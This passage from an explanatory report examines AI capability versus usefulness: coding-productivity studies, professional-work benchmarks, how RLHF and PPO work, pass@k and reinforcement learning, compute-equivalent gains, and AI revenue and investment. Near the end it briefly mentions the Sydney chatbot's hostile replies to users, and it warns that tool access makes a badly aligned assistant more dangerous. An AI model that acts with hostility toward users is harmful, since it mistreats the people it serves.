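A company that used newer tools for longer saw much larger changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they complete within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

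The average rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer each month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The exact figure is uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random. A simpler calculation that treats the gain as a single step gives about 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give between 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard.

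The developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. But some of the fixes may have repaired faults that AI-written code had introduced, and the data are not enough to tell whether they did. He and colleagues say that their checks are evidence against gaming the target and "do not show the value of the added code".

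Monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, also rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending may still be worthwhile, since $856 is small compared with an engineer's monthly salary.

The larger burden fell on reviewers, each of whom had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also commented less, and they more often approved changes without commenting at all. Developers reversed more changes after accepting them, but reversals grew more slowly than pull requests, so the share of changes reversed did not rise. That is evidence against a sudden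 drop in quality, although a count of reversals can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Supervision may now take less work, or the company may have postponed some of that work.

He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on AI spending. Even there, the gain was uneven. Pull requests rose by 44% in collections of code created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

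In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the extra code through to publicly released software. They combined AI usage records with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

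The study covered three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task alone. Together, these tools raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for users) by only 30%. The gap between code written and software released was even wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

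Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by "weak links". Code is only one input to a release, and people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to publish. How much the extra code helps depends on how easily it can replace this human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the inputs cannot replace each other at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code and human effort have equal weight, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, the standard formula with this elasticity is:

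output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort. Both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code could raise it by more than that. More human effort, or tools that take over some of the review, would raise this limit. He and colleagues found a growing load on reviewers, which is the kind of bottleneck this model describes.

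Releases are also of little use if nobody uses them. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that firms build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit.

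*Who is using AI to code* (2026), published in *Science*, finds a similar gap on a larger scale. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but this raised quarterly online code contributions by only an estimated 3.6%. Experienced developers gained, while those early in their careers showed no significant benefit. The study again measures the number of contributions rather than their value.

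### Tests built from professional work

Workplace studies take months and can rarely isolate the effect of a particular model. Benchmarks built from professional tasks are faster and cover jobs other than programming. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares two of the best known.

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or declare a tie.

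When OpenAI announced GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47% of comparisons with professionals' work, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, as Brand and Burnham report. Claude Opus 5 later scored 1,861 on a version run by another organisation, Artificial Analysis, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. These scores are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models with one another, so they don't measure how often a model would match a professional.

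Using 74% as the success rate in the net-value model would be a mistake. An AI's work can lose a comparison and still be acceptable to a client, and an AI that wins most comparisons can still occasionally make an expensive mistake. GDPval also supplies everything needed for a task. The AI gets one set of instructions and produces one answer, whereas an employee can ask what the client meant and has to find the right files among many irrelevant ones.

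The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. It contains 240 projects from 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements and product designs, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

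The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the index's projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, so by either figure it failed on more than four projects in five.

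Some failures are hard to spot. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successful, nearly three times the rate that human judges gave. Checking such work properly means opening the files in professional software, so a client using the AI would have to put substantial effort into supervising it.

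Clients paid about $600 per project on average, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per attempt. Because most attempts failed, each acceptable project would cost about $950 if every attempt used the full $150, not counting the cost of checking. The true figure is probably lower, since many attempts stayed under the limit.

The index can also understate usefulness. An AI draft that saves a designer ten hours counts as a failure if it falls short of the finished work. The index includes only projects that people could judge by looking or listening, so it leans towards design and video, where AI has been weaker than it is with text. A single model can be much more useful to one profession than to another. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 4% on the index but 30% on APEX-Agents, a test with tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

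On the Remote Labor Index, AI success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. METR's time horizon assumes instead that tasks become harder for AI as they take people longer, which fits software tasks well. Current models can do some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. These findings support METR's warning about applying its results to other kinds of work.

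### Usefulness that rises without added power

Usefulness can also rise while abilities stay about the same, most simply when the price falls. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of general ability at about 40% of the cost per task. A customer using Fable 5.1 could therefore switch and get similar results for less money, at least on the kinds of task in the index.

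The price per task can fall even when list prices rise. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for Astra as for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, measured per token, the small unit of text that models read and write. But models differ widely in how many tokens they need. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task. Astra wrote about 5 million tokens and took less than half as long as Opus 5.5, which wrote more than 21 million.

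A lower price can still add to optimisation power indirectly, because it allows more attempts for the same money. If a system succeeds at a task one time in five, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one and the failures do no harm. A mathematical proof that a computer can check meets both conditions, but a fraudulent bank transfer does not if a failed attempt sets off an alarm.

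Practice can also make the same tool more useful. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. After nine months it was about double. Learning probably explains part of this, since people find out which tasks to delegate and how to describe them. But new Claude models came out during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new models from that of experience.

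A better interface comes closest to a pure gain in usefulness. If a code editor highlights every line the AI has changed, a developer can check the work faster, even though the AI writes the same code as before. ChatGPT's chat window similarly made AI more useful to people who had never used an API.

Connecting a system to other software is a more mixed case, since tools also add to what the system can do. An assistant that can open a firm's calendar and files saves employees from copying information into a chat. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents over 30 professional applications and the ability to click and type on a screen. It also added a second AI that criticised each draft until the first had fixed the problems, and found that this improved the results. Access to a company's email or payment system lets an assistant act without waiting for a person, which makes it more convenient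 but also makes a badly aligned one more dangerous.

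## What training on human feedback changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, whereas a lower price or a better chat window leaves the model unchanged. So it is harder to tell whether RLHF gives a model new power or only makes its existing abilities easier to use.

### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They used a screening test to choose 40 contractors as labellers. GPT-3 first learned to imitate the labellers' own responses to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already tended to answer requests, and the later training started from it.

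The second step produces the reward model from labellers' rankings of several responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for this. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. The standard way to train it is to use the difference between two scores as a prediction of what a labeller will choose:

chance that a labeller prefers the first response = σ(r₁ − r₂)

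Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index. If the two responses score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the labeller chooses the first is 73%. If the labeller chose the first, training pushes the two scores further apart. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

The third step updates the "policy", which is the usual name in reinforcement learning for the model in training. The policy writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scores them without any human help. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely. PPO limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability:

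objective = min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

ρ (rho) is the token's new probability divided by its old one. A is the "advantage", meaning how much better the result was than expected. The "clip" function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. Suppose a token in a good response had a probability of 10% and ε is 0.2. Once its probability reaches 12%, raising it further earns nothing more in that update.

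Many small updates can still add up to a large change, and the policy may drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(new probability of the response ÷ its original probability)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. The best policy under this rule multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model answers a question 10% of the time and otherwise lists more questions. If answers earn a reward of 3 and lists earn 0, the best policy answers 69% of the time. With the same reward of 3, a response that the starting model gave once in a billion tries would appear only about seven times in a billion.

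This arithmetic supports the view that RLHF mainly brings out what is already there. But it does not set a firm limit on what RLHF can change, because a large enough reward or a weak enough penalty can make a very rare response common. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so whether a response was "already there" is a matter of degree.

### Results from InstructGPT and GPT-4

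Labellers preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. The test prompts came from customers whose data Ouyang and colleagues had not used in training. In a preliminary check, labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

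The gains included fewer fabrications as well as better style. In tasks such as summarising a text, where the response should contain only information from that text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This means fewer failures to pay for in the simple model of net value and more reliable steps in a long plan, so this part of the improvement counts under both senses of "capabilities".

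Other results look more like easier access to abilities the model already had. InstructGPT could follow instructions to summarise computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although such instructions were very rare in its additional training. GPT-3 could also do these tasks, but it needed more careful prompting.

The choice of test also affected how large the improvement seemed. Customers asked the model to generate text in nearly 46% of their prompts, and to classify something in only 3.5%. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions. They measured each model against the same baseline, a model trained only on the labellers' demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to this baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN and T0 versions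 to it only 30% and 27% of the time. Training on the tasks that researchers use as tests was therefore a poor substitute for training on what customers wanted.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares abilities before and after RLHF more directly. OpenAI gave the base model and the RLHF model multiple-choice questions from more than two dozen exams, including university entrance tests and sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

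Scores on individual exams changed much more. The RLHF model scored 72% in AP Chemistry, an exam for American secondary-school students, against the base model's 58%. In AP Microeconomics it scored 77% against the base model's 90%, but that exam had only 30 multiple-choice questions, so the drop amounts to four answers. The average over all the exams is better evidence than any single result.

OpenAI put worked examples in the multiple-choice prompts, which showed the base model what kind of text to produce. It did not compare the models on essays and other free responses, because the RLHF model's ability to follow instructions would probably have given it an advantage. The near-identical averages therefore support only the claim that RLHF barely changed what GPT-4 could do on exam questions when the prompt already made up for the base model's main weakness.

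On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses correct answers over popular misconceptions, the base GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version did much better. A base model learns to predict what people write, and people often write things that are false. Some of the gain from RLHF may therefore come from using knowledge the model already had, though the scores alone cannot show how much.

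A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability are right. The base GPT-4 came close to this on a set of multiple-choice questions. Users preferred the model after its later training, but OpenAI found that this training "hurts calibration significantly". Poor calibration can make a model less economically useful, since a firm whose employees check only the low-probability answers would miss more mistakes. It can also reduce optimisation power, since choosing between risky actions requires good estimates of what will happen.

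### One attempt or many

The exam scores depend on a single answer to each question. Researchers who want to know what a model could do with more chances use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. The ranking of two models can change with k. In an invented example, Model A has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test, while Model B has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

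| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

Most customers would find B far more useful, because it usually gets the answer right the first time. But A could be more useful to a customer who can check answers automatically. A needs 50 attempts on average to solve a problem, which would cost $2.50 at 5 cents per attempt. Checking 50 attempts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take a person more than eight hours.

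Whether A or B has more optimisation power depends on whether the checker counts as part of the system. With a reliable checker and enough computing time, A can eventually solve every problem, including those that B never solves. Part of that power comes from the checker, because picking out the one attempt in 50 that works is worth about 5.6 bits in Yudkowsky's measure. Without a checker, A almost always fails, and B has much more power to bring about a chosen result.

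Taking a vote among A's answers may not help either. If A gives one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, that answer will usually get more votes than the correct one. Pass@k counts a correct answer as a success even if nobody could have identified it as correct.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which does not require a reward model to predict human preferences. A mathematical solution gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and a program gets 1 if it passes a set of tests. The gains in mathematics and programming led many people to think that this training produces new ways of reasoning, much as reinforcement learning produces new strategies in game-playing systems.

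Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea with pass@k. They compared how well openly available models solved problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after such training. Their mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 attempts each.

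In one training run, the average single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The training had moved the model some way from A's profile towards B's. The model solved familiar kinds of problems more reliably, but no longer solved some that it had occasionally solved before.

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They checked the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved in one set of school mathematics problems, each of which it got right less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution used valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and they are even less likely to come from luck because a random program would almost never pass all the tests.

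They also checked whether the base model could have produced the trained model's solutions. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also gave relatively high probabilities to the trained model's written solutions, but this check used solutions to only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

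Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what current methods of this kind can achieve. But in their tests of distillation, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, still did much better than its base model when both had many attempts. Training after the base stage can therefore add abilities, at least if a better teacher is available.

The way this reinforcement learning works suggests why a model may lose the ability to solve some hard problems. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, the model made eight attempts at each training problem. If its chance of success is 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. Methods that compare attempts at the same problem then get no training signal from it, because every attempt earned the same reward. With 32 attempts, this happens 72% of the time. Raising the number from 8 to 32 slightly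 improved pass@k, but the base model still overtook the trained one at large k.

Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models with the training methods of early 2025, so their results cannot establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. They leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. Another possible remedy is a curriculum, which starts with easier problems so that the model succeeds often enough to learn. The matter was still in dispute in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appeared. Its title is an affirmative answer to Yue and colleagues' question.

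Even if reinforcement learning only made existing abilities more reliable, it could still add a great deal of optimisation power, because gains in reliability multiply over a long plan. The untrained model may easily manage every step, but in practice only the trained model can finish the plan. The untrained model would need many tries, which it may not get outside a test.

### When a hidden ability counts

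Whether RLHF only elicits abilities a model already has depends on what it means for a model to have an ability it does not normally show. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose a test based on philosophical work about human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they give it a technical meaning and do not assume that a model is an agent.

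The test explains why a base model's poor response to a plain request is weak evidence of inability. When GPT-3 replied to a question with more questions, it was continuing the text plausibly, so in a sense it was not trying to answer. If a better prompt led it to answer reliably, then on this account it already had the capability.

The word "reliably" also matters. Model A, with its 2% success rate, would not normally count as able to solve any of the problems, whereas B could solve 70% of them. Yue and colleagues use a much weaker standard, under which a problem is within a model's potential if any one of its attempts succeeds. Applying Harding and Sharadin's test to the same models, one could say that reinforcement learning did add capabilities, because it turned rare successes into reliable ones.

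Evaluators also have to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and parameters, and treat prompts, content filters and the method of choosing each token as background conditions. They consider this choice largely a convention. If evaluators always keep some added software in place, it makes sense to count that software as part of the model. A program that makes 256 attempts and checks them could then count as part of the system being tested, which would favour A.

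If a model is defined by its parameters, any success with a new prompt is a success of the original model, because prompting does not change the parameters. RLHF does change them, so strictly speaking InstructGPT is a different model from GPT-3, and its successes do not prove that GPT-3 could have done the same. They are still good evidence that it could if the training was too light to teach much.

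Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model could not write it by itself. Claims about what people can do with a model concern its usefulness.

Evaluators should also test an ability much as people will use it. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a good test contains many such reviews. So a plain request is the right test of what ordinary customers will get from a model, while a skilled prompt is a better test of what a determined expert could do with it.

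### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, take a different approach. They ask how much more computing power, or compute, a developer would have needed in the original training to get the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and one calculates it as follows:

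1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Apply the technique, such as RLHF or a new way of prompting, and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of compute that would have produced the second result without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means the technique improved the score as much as five times the training compute would have. For InstructGPT, the gain varies enormously with the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on labellers' preferences. Training on the labellers' demonstrations improved the results more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and RLHF then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying these factors gives the figure of 3,900. This extra training used only about 0.3% as much compute as the original training.

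Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic because it is based on labellers' preferences, which the training was designed to satisfy. On TruthfulQA and two tests of summarising, the smallest InstructGPT model beat the largest GPT-3, which implies a gain of more than 130-fold. On many other language tests, the training brought no gain. Its effect therefore ranged from nothing to the equivalent of thousands of times the original compute, depending on what people wanted the model to do.

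A high figure can also mean that extra compute does little for a particular test. Suppose a technique adds 4 points on each of two tests. If ten times the compute adds 1 point on the first test, matching the technique would take 10,000 times the compute. If ten times the compute adds 20 points on the second, matching it would take only about 1.6 times the compute. Using this method, Davidson and colleagues estimated a figure of 1.2 million for a model trained on scientific papers. They treat some of these figures as implausibly high.

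They also warn that a technique with a gain of 5 on one test is not necessarily as valuable overall as five times the compute. Extra training compute usually improves performance on many tasks, so it raises what Hendrycks calls general capabilities. Many techniques that need less compute help with only a few tasks. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, mainly helps with arithmetic.

The measure counts elicitation as a gain even if the model learns nothing. Asking a model to reason step by step requires no extra training, yet on two sets of mathematics problems it improved one model's results about as much as using nine times the training compute would have. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one can say that the model could already solve these problems before the prompt changed. Both descriptions can be true, since the measure reflects how useful the ability is once elicited,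 while the account concerns whether the model had it.

Some techniques help a model that solves a problem in only some of its attempts to give a correct final answer more often. In one experiment reviewed by Davidson and colleagues, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a second model, called a verifier, chose the one it rated most likely to be correct. A model with 6 billion parameters using this method did better than one with 175 billion that had also trained on the problems but gave only one answer. The compute-equivalent gain was more than 26, but answering each problem took about 200 times as much computation, which is worthwhile only if a correct answer is valuable enough.

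Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators test for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available and still treat the result as a lower bound. Someone may find a better technique after the model's release, and a user can often apply it for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model. A hidden ability therefore matters for safety even if no current customer benefits from it.

### Intelligence without usefulness

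If we measure intelligence by training compute, a base model already has almost all the intelligence of the finished product. Early chat models got more than 99.9% of their training steps before anyone taught them to follow instructions. On this view, a base model is like a forklift without a driver, strong but in need of direction. RLHF provides some of that direction and can make the model much more useful while adding little intelligence.

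If this argument is right and a base model has no goals of its own, only the much smaller part that directs it needs aligning. People who want to stop a harmful system could also build on an equally intelligent base model, so the harmful system would not automatically be smarter than its opponents. But a very powerful base model could still cause damage without any harmful goal, for example through biases learned from its data.

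However, a training step's share of the compute is an imperfect guide to how much it contributes. InstructGPT's extra training used little compute, but it cut the rate of made-up information roughly in half on some tasks. The argument also fits the light RLHF of 2022 better than later training, since Bengio and colleagues found that capability gains increasingly come from training after the base model. Reinforcement learning can also generate its own training material. In chess and Go, systems that learned by playing against themselves went beyond the human games that earlier systems had copied. A language model could do something similar wherever a computer can check its work, and then the later training might supply much of the model's intelligence as well as direct it.

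## How usefulness leads to more powerful systems

Useful products attract revenue and investment, which speed up AI development. This is the investment effect. Even if RLHF mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, a model that follows instructions sells better than one that does not, and the money can pay for a stronger successor. A technique could therefore bring a more powerful model closer without adding any optimisation power to today's model.

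Some people conclude that practical alignment work is "accelerationist", meaning that it hastens the arrival of very powerful AI. They argue that newspapers would still be mentioning AI only on their inside pages if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages soon after its release in 2016. They compare alignment techniques to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, which help make the weapon possible because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

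A related claim is that advances in alignment almost always shorten the time until very powerful AI. Companies almost immediately adopt any better way of making a system do what they want, both in their products and in tools for their own developers. An obedient model can be a coding assistant for the people building its successor, and a truthful one can answer their questions.

Both claims depend on a chain of causes. A more useful product has to bring in money, the money has to buy computing power and staff, and these have to produce more powerful models. In a shorter route, AI researchers use the models to speed up their own work.

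### From a useful product to revenue and investment

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work. A group of customers that had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending roughly $900, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

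Customers also paid for far more of Anthropic's development. Revenue covered about 35% of the company's operating costs in the first half of 2025 and about 96% a year later. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, was a $72.4 billion accounting charge that arose mainly from the rise in Anthropic's own value, so the loss gives a misleading picture of the business. All these figures come from the company, but they are more reliable than claims in a blog post because it can face legal penalties for misstating its accounts in a prospectus.

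A product can also be very useful without earning its maker much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the value consumers get from AI chatbots, beyond what they pay, is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. Competition can push prices down, and some products compete with their maker's existing business. Alphabet admits that its AI answers and Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

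Revenue can also grow faster than usefulness. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Firms that pay for AI because they expect such gains may cut their spending if productivity does not rise.

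Investors' money depends even more on expectations. Cunningham and colleagues say AI companies fund their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue. This fits Anthropic's recent accounts less well than its earlier ones, but investors have still given it far more than it has used. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

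That willingness can fade quickly, even when a company's product has not become less useful. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Yet Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some current and prospective investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion in October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier.

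### From money to computing power and stronger models

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta own much of the infrastructure on which AI companies depend. These four companies spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Some of this pays for things other than AI, so the totals overstate spending on AI.

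Such growth is becoming harder to finance. According to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), the four companies' capital spending took up 64% of the cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026 it took up more than 99%, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares. Any further increase in spending has to come from higher earnings, savings, borrowing or new shareholders.

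Companies that have the money for computing power cannot always get it. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. In the United States, local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

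Contracts can also oblige a company to keep spending on computing after demand weakens. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $518 billion of computing commitments that it largely could not cancel. That is nearly eight years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If customers bought less than Anthropic expected, it would still have to pay for much of this capacity, and it could use the idle chips for research and training models until its money ran out.

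A sudden rise in demand for a product can also hold back research until new computing capacity arrives, because chips being used to serve customers are unavailable for training. Anthropic's $8.95 billion bill for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 covered both training models and running them for customers.

Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that doubling a model's training compute raises its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The estimate comes from comparing different models, not from an experiment.

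Developers may also choose not to train a model they can afford. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. A delay at one company may only let its competitors catch up, but regulation could delay training across the whole industry.

### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, a researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI published a defence of that work. He thought RLHF had a small effect on AI companies' finances at the time. He argued that training models to imitate good responses worked nearly as well, that other methods could fix many obvious problems, and that companies would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially.

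He also thought the work had real benefits for alignment. Researchers could study the failures of human feedback much better once they had a working system, and several more ambitious alignment methods need the same components. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

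A critic replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

The researcher gave other explanations for ChatGPT's success. It was easy to access, OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought that training on good example conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect on the public. This fits John Schulman's remark that ChatGPT's raw abilities were not much different from those of earlier models.

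Comparisons between training methods only partly support either side. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on responses that people rated highly, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. The researcher saw only modest differences between them, although other changes in training may have affected the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, however, preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only on demonstrations, and the margin was wider than "nearly as well" suggests, though their preferences do not show how many more customers would pay for it.

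Such averages may also miss a few disastrous answers, and a company deciding whether to release a product may care more about avoiding those than about making its answers slightly better. In the net-value model, a disastrous answer corresponds to a large loss L. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile replies caused an outcry in February 2023. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that this made it commercially unviable.

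The example is only weak evidence. The claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, and another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Poor training data may have been the cause. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users more ways to manipulate it.

The two also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have done the same work. The critic observed that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which shared many people with the OpenAI effort. The researcher thought that Schulman's team would have developed RLHF or something equally good. One commenter objected that if others would have done the work anyway, its safety benefits must also have been close to zero. The researcher answered that doing something sooner matters, and that the benefits of having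 it early must then be compared with the harm.

### What $10 billion is worth in time

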